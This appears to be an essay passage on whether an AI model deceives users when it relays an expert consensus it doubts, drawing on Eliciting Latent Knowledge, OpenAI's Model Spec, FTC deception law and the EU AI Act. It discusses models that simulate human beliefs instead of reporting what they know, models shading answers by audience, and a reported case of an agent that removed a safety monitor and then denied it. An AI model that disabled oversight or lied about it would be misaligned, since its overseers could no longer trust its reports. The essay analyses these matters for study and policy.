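It seems odd to put a medical reference service and a propaganda outlet in the same category, but defenders of the belief-based standard can reply that the alternatives need someone to decide which sources are reliable. China's regulators could adopt a truth-based standard, appoint their own evaluators, and find that Qwen3's answers about 1989 pass. They could also object that Casademunt and colleagues took their reference facts from American models. Those facts are well documented, but a standard that works only with honest evaluators gives the least protection where a government chooses them. Under the belief-based standard, evaluators compare a model's statements with its own judgements, so they don't have to decide what happened in 1989. If a model had privately doubted the claim about COVID in early 2020, this comparison could also have flagged the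 mismatch long before anyone could score the claim itself.

The first argument for the other standards is that users ask about the drug or about Tiananmen, and few want to know what the model believes. A user who learns something true about a drug is better off than one who learns something false about a massacre, and a standard that omits this difference omits most of what makes deception harmful.

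The belief-based standard can also favour the worse system. It classes Qwen3, which still contains the facts, as deceptive, but may not class a model that way if it has absorbed so much state media that it has no other view, even though both tell users the same thing. A government could exploit this by removing the contrary evidence from the training data, which is the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warned of.

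The second argument is stronger if the standard is meant to measure harm or to stand alone as a rule. If the standard is meant to establish whether what a model says reveals its own assessment, the equal verdict is correct, because neither model's statements reveal this.

The two sources may also differ in why they change their positions. Experts are supposed to change theirs when the evidence changes, as the paediatricians eventually did about peanuts, whereas an official line may change only when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a ministry and the experts were each right about 70 per cent of the claims that a model doubted. Truth-based and effect-based standards would treat repeating the ministry and repeating the experts alike, but this difference would still be a reason to distrust the ministry. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle propaganda requests, makes a related point: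 a model that censors well-documented criticism of China "filters by political sensitivity, not by falsehood".

The sources of the claims may also differ in whether they believe them. When a model relays a medical consensus that it doubts, the claim comes from people who have studied the question and believe the answer. The officials who issue a line about 1989 may not believe it themselves. The medical claim can therefore be defended as a report of someone's sincere opinion, but that defense may not be available for the official line. A belief-based standard that examined the source's beliefs as well as the model's could distinguish the two cases without measuring reliability.

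### Two kinds of reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a more general version of this gap between what a model knows and what it says in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. The AI considers plans too complicated for people to follow, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

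The developers therefore add a component called a reporter, which has access to the AI's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- **The direct translator** finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and expresses it in terms that people understand.
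- **The human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever the person would be right. If the thief has left a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator to the human simulator, and it favors the simulator when people make labeling mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 30 wrong, and the AI knows the right answer to all of them. The direct translator matches 970 labels. The human simulator matches all 1,000 because it reproduces the mistakes, so training rewards it more.

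Better-informed labellers would help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to advance human science as far as possible, then labelling cases with that improved understanding. A reporter could still succeed by reasoning as the best-informed human would, and it would miss any tampering that relied on something outside human science. Penalising the simulator directly is also difficult. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state. But a reporter could satisfy this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a human viewer would find possible.

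### Which reporter is the doubting model?

When the doubting model answers "Yes, p", it acts as a human simulator, with the experts in place of the person watching the video. Its answer would change if the experts changed their minds about the drug, even if its own credence stayed at 0.3. If only the model had the results of a decisive new trial, it would give the same answer despite its changed credence. A direct translator's answer would follow its credence in both cases.

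But Christiano and colleagues worried about developers who want a translator and get a simulator by accident. The developer of a consensus-relaying model wants the simulator, and has good reason to if the experts are better judges than the model. In the diamond example, the AI understands the situation better than any human does, so a simulator leaves out the information people need.

They also count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model knows it is wrong. Qwen3's denials of documented events come close to meeting this test. The answer "Yes, p" does not, since a model with a credence of 0.3 in p doesn't know that p is false.

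Attributing the claim to experts changes the classification, because the model knows what most experts hold. "Most experts hold that p" directly translates the model's knowledge about the experts, and adding "though I would put it at about 30 per cent" also translates its own assessment of the drug. Simulating the experts misleads a user about the model's assessment only when the model presents the result as its own answer.

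Qwen3 fits neither description well. It seems to produce what a regulator would accept, which may differ from what it has learned and from what any informed person believes. Some of Ozerov's results also suggest that models adapt their answers to an audience. Chinese models were more favourable to China when he asked in Chinese than in English, and models generally became less favourable when he told them they were working in the United States. Waight and colleagues could attribute the language effect to state media in Chinese training text. That explains the location effect less well, because a developer can change the stated location without changing the language of the question.

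This suggests testing a developer's claim that its model relays expert consensus by asking the model the same question in different languages and on behalf of users who work in different countries. Experts' view of whether a drug prevents strokes does not depend on either. If the model's answer changes, and national medical guidelines don't explain the difference, the model is relaying something other than expert consensus.

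## OpenAI's Model Spec on stating the best-supported position

OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in a document called the Model Spec. A model answering a factual question should emphasise the positions with the most scientific support, and it should not lie or mislead by omission. Both rules apply even when the model doubts the expert consensus.

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and the newest on 29 October 2026. In the newest version, OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under the new rules, models should still approach questions objectively unless a user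 or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, though OpenAI had reworded many passages.

### Five rules and their authority

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives most rules one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a root rule during a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developer-level instructions come mainly from businesses that build products on the model. Users and developers can override a user-level default with an explicit instruction, and they can override a guideline even implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

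| Rule | Level | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an objective point of view | User | On factual questions, use reliable sources and emphasise positions with the "strongest scientific support" |
| Do not lie | User | Make no intentionally untrue statements, and do not deliberately withhold what would materially change the user's understanding of the truth |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does |
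| Don't have an agenda | None shown | Never steer the user towards aims of the model's own, for instance by concealing relevant facts |
| No topic is off limits | Guideline | Never avoid a topic just because it is sensitive or controversial |

Because the ban on lying is a user-level default, a developer can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and does not want users to know. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers it, Fred should answer that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it doesn't want the model to enforce truthfulness. Mowshowitz reports that explicit instructions still override user-level rules in the 2026 version.

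A developer who tells the model to give the expert consensus chooses which position it presents. Unlike Fred's instruction, the developer's instruction does not explicitly tell the model to hide its doubts, so the ban on lying still applies.

Like OpenAI, Microsoft has a published rulebook, which it released in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more.

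### The four replies under these rules

It is unclear whether the flat assertion, "Yes, p", is an intentionally untrue statement, since the model thinks p is only probably false. The ban on omission is easier to apply, because a user deciding whether to take a drug would likely see the matter differently if they knew the model thinks the drug is probably useless. The flat assertion also fails to meet OpenAI's expectations that the model be forthright about its confidence and especially explicit about uncertainty when a mistake could cause serious physical harm.

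A kind motive does not excuse misleading a user, because the Model Spec also bans white lies. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model must not reassure him that she will. By the same reasoning, it should not tell patients that a drug works just to keep them taking it. The rule against having an agenda is less relevant because it covers the model's own aims, and the consensus policy is the developer's.

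The attributed report is true and the model believes it, but it leaves out the same doubt. OpenAI accepts a similar answer when a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The model may say that some people believe in her and some don't, because a parent might be listening with a child. That answer reports what people believe without saying that she isn't real. An adult asking about a stroke drug has no comparable reason to want an evasive answer, so the model should mention its doubt.

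The third reply does this and, except for its percentage, satisfies all five rules. OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", not in percentages, unless someone asks for figures. "Most experts hold that p, but I think they may well be wrong" would fit better than "I would put it at about 30 per cent". This wording is less informative, since a model might use it at a credence of 0.2 or 0.5, but the user can ask for a figure.

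Declining to answer is acceptable if the model has nothing useful to offer, but not if its only reason is that the drug is controversial. OpenAI applies the same principle to Tiananmen Square, which Qwen3 models often misreport. When a user asks for the square's story, a refusal breaks the rule, and so does a reply that describes its history but leaves out the 1989 massacre. For questions that touch on confidential information, OpenAI ranks refusing above a lie of omission, and a lie of omission above an outright lie. If the same order applied to the drug, declining would be better than either the flat assertion or an attributed report that hid an important doubt.

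### Whose assessment counts as scientific support

"Strongest scientific support" could mean the position most experts accept or the one the model itself judges the evidence to favour. OpenAI's example of a factual question, whether the earth is flat, does not show which is meant, because the experts and the evidence agree. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have such clear-cut answers that readers learn nothing from them about difficult cases.

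Two other parts of the 2025 version favour reporting the expert consensus. One is the instruction to use reliable sources. The other is the guidance on AI consciousness, where the model should say that the question is open, partly because OpenAI believes this reflects the current scientific consensus. But where a topic has several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", so OpenAI evidently regards acceptance and evidence as separate.

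If the parent had asked about peanuts in 2005, a model that followed the accepted view would have said yes, while one that followed the evidence would have said there was very little evidence.

The choice also determines how OpenAI's advice on uncertainty applies. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Suppose these outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −5 points. The table shows each reply's expected score at the model's own credence in p and at 0.9, a credence the experts might hold.

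| Reply | Expected score at 0.3 | Expected score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat "yes" | −2.9 | +1.3 |
| Hedged "yes" | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged "no" | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Flat "no" | −0.1 | −4.3 |

The flat "yes" scores worst by the model's own estimate but best by the experts'. How much the model should hedge depends on the penalties, which OpenAI does not specify. If the penalty for a confident wrong answer were only 3 points, the flat "no" would score slightly higher than the hedged one at a credence of 0.3.

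Following the evidence does not guarantee sincerity either. The model that gave p a credence of 0.3 from its own reading of the trials raised its credence to 0.8 after counting the opinions of five experts. If scientific support means only the trials and other direct evidence, this model would have to emphasise that the drug does not work while believing that it probably does.

The rule on objectivity uses the word "emphasise", and a model can emphasise a position without asserting it. It can first report the experts' view as theirs and then give its own. The rules on objectivity and lying have the same authority, so neither overrides the other, but this reply satisfies both on either reading. They conflict only when the model can't give both views, as when a user insists on a one-word answer. If the experts' answer is "yes" and the model's is "no", "unsure" would probably mislead least.

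### Telling users about the policy

Suppose a developer instructs a model to give all measurements in metric units. An American user asks how hot to set the oven, and the model answers "180 degrees". The figure is correct in Celsius, but an oven set to 180 degrees Fahrenheit will barely cook anything. The model has misled the user by applying its instruction silently. It could have prevented this by adding "Celsius", without mentioning the instruction.

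A consensus policy can mislead in the same way when a user takes "yes" to be the model's own assessment. Adding "according to most experts" clarifies the answer, much as adding "Celsius" clarifies a temperature. But while anyone can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, the user can't work out from the experts' view that the model's credence is 0.3. The attribution identifies the answer's source, but the model still has to add that it disagrees.

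For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits to making the important rules behind its models' behaviour visible, mainly through the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) highlights a further commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity in these products through system messages, the instructions OpenAI adds to conversations. It also acknowledges that the Spec does not record every internal policy distinction.

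OpenAI encourages outside developers to be equally open but does not require it. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI treats this as correct, while admitting that the user may not know about the instruction. It defends user-level defaults by arguing that an explicit instruction keeps a change of factual stance transparent. The change is transparent to whoever writes the instruction, but users typically cannot see a developer's instructions.

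Even a user who has read the whole Spec could be misled by "Yes, p". They would know that the model favours well-supported positions, but also that OpenAI has told it not to lie and to be open about its confidence. They would reasonably conclude from an unhedged "yes" that the model has no serious doubt. Publishing a consensus rule together with a ban on lying therefore makes a hidden doubt harder to guess, unless the developer also discloses that the model may state positions it does not believe.

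For one kind of omission, OpenAI already requires models to tell users directly, not just to rely on a public document. If local law forces a model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must say in each response what type of information is missing and why. This is a system-level rule, so developers cannot switch it off. A similar rule for answers the model doubts need not add caveats to most replies. In the earlier example, the model doubted 40 of 1,000 consensus answers, so it would add a warning to 4 per cent of its replies.

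A published rule also informs people only while it is current, so readers have to keep up with changes. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) said that later updates would not each get a blog post. The update of 18 August 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes affect how a model should answer factual questions. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of the February 2025 version, raised the more serious concern that unless OpenAI committed to continue publishing the full rules, it could start keeping the real ones secret without breaking any promise.

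### What OpenAI's own tests measure

In March 2026, OpenAI released tests of how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific requirements. Each conversation comes with a note on what counts as compliance in that case. The model under test writes a reply, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades it five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

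GPT-4o passed 72 per cent of the tests and GPT-5 Thinking passed 89 per cent. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, passed 84 and 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe list honesty and transparency among the areas that improved, but their written summary does not single out objectivity. GPT-5 Thinking scored at least 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in almost all the main sections of the Spec. Some of the rise was predictable, because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they do not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such questions come up in real use. There are fewer than three prompts for each requirement, and they cover simple everyday situations, with no attempts to trick the model.

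The main limitation in the case of the doubting model is that the grader is given the Spec, the conversation and the note, but no measure of what the model believes. "Yes, p" looks the same whether the model's credence in p is 0.3 or 0.95, so it should get the same grade. A grader that can draw on the medical literature would probably mark the answer as accurate.

*SpecEval* (2025) applied a similar method from outside OpenAI, testing 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave. It also used language models as judges, and found inconsistencies of up to 20 per cent. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin reports that, a week before the October 2026 revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

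Investigators can check a denial like that against a record of what the agent did. To detect a doubt about a drug, OpenAI would have to give the grader a separate estimate of the model's credence along with the reply.

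## Deception in consumer law and the EU AI Act

A company can break American consumer law by misleading its customers even if it believed everything it told them. The European Union's AI Act also prohibits some deceptive techniques because of their effects. Both laws are therefore closer to the effect-based definitions that some AI researchers use than to the traditional definition of lying. The laws apply to the company behind a chatbot, since nobody can sue or fine the model itself.

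### The American test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and in a policy statement sent to Congress the FTC (1983) explained what it counts as deception:

1. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer must be acting reasonably in the circumstances.
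3. The representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product or service.

The FTC does not have to show that a claim has misled anyone. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A claim can be deceptive even if it would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Outlandish misreadings don't count, so a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

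None of the three parts mentions intent. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant. A company that steers its chatbot's answers to protect its reputation therefore can't defend itself by showing that it never meant to mislead. Consumers who act on a false impression lose just as much whether or not the seller intended it. Evidence of intent can still help the FTC, which presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. The FTC also presumes that a missing fact is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it.

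Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on the speaker's state of mind. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but it needed the government's consent, which it mostly failed to get. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they had honestly believed what they said. A false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. American law is similar, but also covers speakers who are less confident than they imply.

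A customer who lost money by relying on a salesman's false statement "Yes, p" could sue him for fraud if the salesman's credence in p was 0.3. When a chatbot makes the statement, the fraud claim depends on what people at the company knew. If nobody there had looked at the model's credence, the claim would probably fail, but the FTC could still bring a deception case. The FTC's test therefore mostly removes a developer's incentive to avoid checking what its models believe.

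### Does "yes" mean "this is my assessment"?

"Yes, p" is an express claim that the drug works. If the drug doesn't work, the claim is false, and the FTC normally treats health claims as material. It may not matter that the company sells the chatbot rather than the drug. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which affected how owners maintained their cars rather than whether they bought them.

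If the drug works, a deception case must be based on something the answer implies. According to the FTC, most advertisements that make objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. Here the company has a basis, because most experts accept that the drug works.

The answer may also imply that the chatbot has weighed the evidence and concluded that the drug works. If the chatbot had said "I think the drug works", the FTC's rule on opinions would apply. That rule makes a seller liable for an opinion that is not honestly held or that misrepresents its basis. "Yes, p" is not phrased as an opinion, so the FTC would need to show that users take it as one. When an implied meaning isn't clear from the words themselves, the FTC requires evidence such as a survey. For example, it dismissed a complaint against Leonard Porter, who sold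 unmarked craft goods in Alaska, because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods there by hand.

Turri's experiments suggest that many users would assume the chatbot believes what it says, though his participants were judging a human being. Researchers could show people the reply "Yes, p" and ask whether it gives the chatbot's own view of the trials or only what experts say. The FTC would have a case if a significant minority reasonably took the reply as the chatbot's own view and the difference would affect their decisions.

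### The doubt as a material omission

A seller does not have to disclose everything a buyer would find useful. An omission is deceptive when a claim or a reasonable expectation would be misleading without the missing information. In the *Peacock Buick* case, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how their previous owners had used them. The FTC found that buyers at such prices were likely to assume that earlier use had not seriously reduced the car's value.

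An unhedged "yes" leads users to assume that the speaker has no serious doubt. "Most experts hold that p" is literally true, but the FTC can act on true statements that create a false expectation. Whether this one does depends on how many users hear it as an unhedged "yes".

The doubt must also be material, and it is material only to users who would hesitate if they knew about it. The FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. So the doubt could be material even if the model is badly calibrated and users would do better to ignore it.

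### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

*Article 5* of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, and paragraph 1(a) deals with manipulation and deception. Germany's network regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
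3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. They cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

The full text of *Article 5* makes the third condition stricter. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

The words "or the effect" were added later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without being intended to. A reader might still take "purposefully" to cover deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones, which would make intent a requirement again. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading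 information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. On that account, "purposefully" applies only to manipulation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the sentence differently.

The AI Act differs from the FTC's test mainly in requiring significant harm. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation of its rules, mentions sufficiently important harm to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. A user who takes a useless drug instead of one that works might have a stroke. But if a user adds a cheap, harmless pill to an effective treatment, they lose very little, and the flat assertion would fall outside the ban even though it was false.

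It is also unclear whose probability determines whether harm is "reasonably likely". Suppose that one in 20 users would come to serious harm if the drug were useless, because they would skip a better treatment. By the model's credence of 0.3 that the drug works, the risk to each user is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 per cent. If the experts' credence is 0.9, the risk is 0.5 per cent. The Act sets no threshold, and a company that had relied on the experts would defend the lower figure.

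| Reply | FTC's test | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | Deceptive if p is false and users would act on it, or if users reasonably take it as the model's own view and would act on its doubt | Breach only if it also distorts a decision and significant harm is at least reasonably likely |
| Attributed report | Deceptive if a significant minority reasonably hear an unqualified "yes" and would act on the doubt | Same conditions, but harder to meet because the statement is true |
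| Attributed report with the doubt added | Not deceptive, if users can easily notice and understand the doubt | No breach |
| Declining to answer | Not deceptive, unless the company promised an answer | No breach |

The conclusions about the flat assertion assume that a single wrong answer can be a deceptive practice or technique. Regulators are more likely to pursue a policy that systematically produces such answers, and the FTC proposed doing so in 2026.

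### Two executive orders on truthful AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order (Federal Register, 2025), models must be truthful when users ask for factual information, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

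Another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 11 December. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months late, and approved it for public comment by two votes to none (FTC, 2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and the statement still appears to be a proposal.

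Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate answers and do what users want, as far as technology and resources allow. A company that steers its system towards some other objective without saying so may therefore deceive consumers. Ordinary hallucinations do not count as deception, because they result from the limits of the technology, though a company may still be liable for misrepresenting how often they happen.

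This theory would count against a developer that adopted the consensus policy to avoid controversy, but not against one that adopted it for accuracy. The distinction is consistent with the rule that motive is irrelevant, because under the proposal the company has made a promise about its system's aim and misrepresented that aim. The FTC would not need to prove that the company wanted to mislead anyone.

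A company that publishes a rulebook, as OpenAI does, might still be liable. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a disclosure must make clear that the company is prioritising objectives that consumers did not request or would not expect. Arnold & Porter add that a notice may not be enough if it is buried in the terms of service or obscured by later marketing.

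### True, believed or supported by evidence

The July order's standard depends on truth and evidence, not on what the model believes. A model must acknowledge uncertainty when *reliable information* is incomplete or contradictory. If the doubting model's 0.3 came from conflicting trials, a flat "yes" would violate this requirement. If the trials all agreed and the doubt was a quirk of the model's training, the model could say "yes" without mentioning its doubt.

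The December order is harder to interpret, because an "alteration" requires an original output. Without the consensus policy, the model would have said "Probably not". Whether that output was truthful depends on the trials if "truthful" means supported by evidence, and on the model's credence if it means sincere. If it means true, the answer depends on whether the drug works, and a company might not learn for years whether its policy had altered a truthful output. A model also has no natural, unaltered answer, since its developer's training choices shape everything it says.

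The FTC's proposal states that consumers expect AI systems to have the objective of producing "truthful and accurate outputs", in a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The proposal excuses hallucinations, so it cannot require every answer to be true, only an honest attempt at accuracy. Sayyed objects that it never defines accuracy. He accepts that the word is meaningful for factual questions, but thinks it has no clear application to advice about a marriage or a judgement on a contested period of history. A question about a stroke drug is factual, but the proposal does not specify which answer counts as accurate when the model's differs from the experts'.

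Supporters of the proposal stress how much people now rely on AI systems. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, cites their use in financial, legal and medical decisions. CyberScoop reports that America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". The group claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral truths. The reliance argument is strong for medical questions, because a patient usually can't tell whether an answer about a drug is right.

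Sayyed agrees that consumers should know when a system has unexpected aims, but thinks the FTC has assumed what it ought to prove. The FTC infers an industry-wide promise from slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which he regards as sales talk that nobody takes literally. It also cites a figure that users accept more than 90 per cent of AI answers without checking them. He argues that this is evidence that users rely on the answers, but not of what they believe about the system's aims. The same lack of evidence about users' beliefs would weaken a case against a model that reports a consensus it doubts, though a survey could supply that evidence.

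Critics also see a political slant in the proposal. Its examples of distortion involve aims such as equity, while it exempts undisclosed refusals made for cybersecurity. Sayyed points out that these refusals also steer users away from what they asked for. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that the proposal, by focusing on ideology, may cover speech that the US Constitution strongly protects. The ACLU (2026) notes that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

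The FTC's main example of a state law that might force companies to deceive is Colorado's AI Act, which may make companies liable for discriminatory results. Sayyed replies that a company can obey such a law without deceiving anyone if it tells users that it has done so. Suppose a state required medical chatbots to give the official guideline on every drug. A model that doubted the guideline could comply by giving it and adding that its own assessment was less favourable. The state law would conflict with federal law only if it also forbade the model to mention its doubt.
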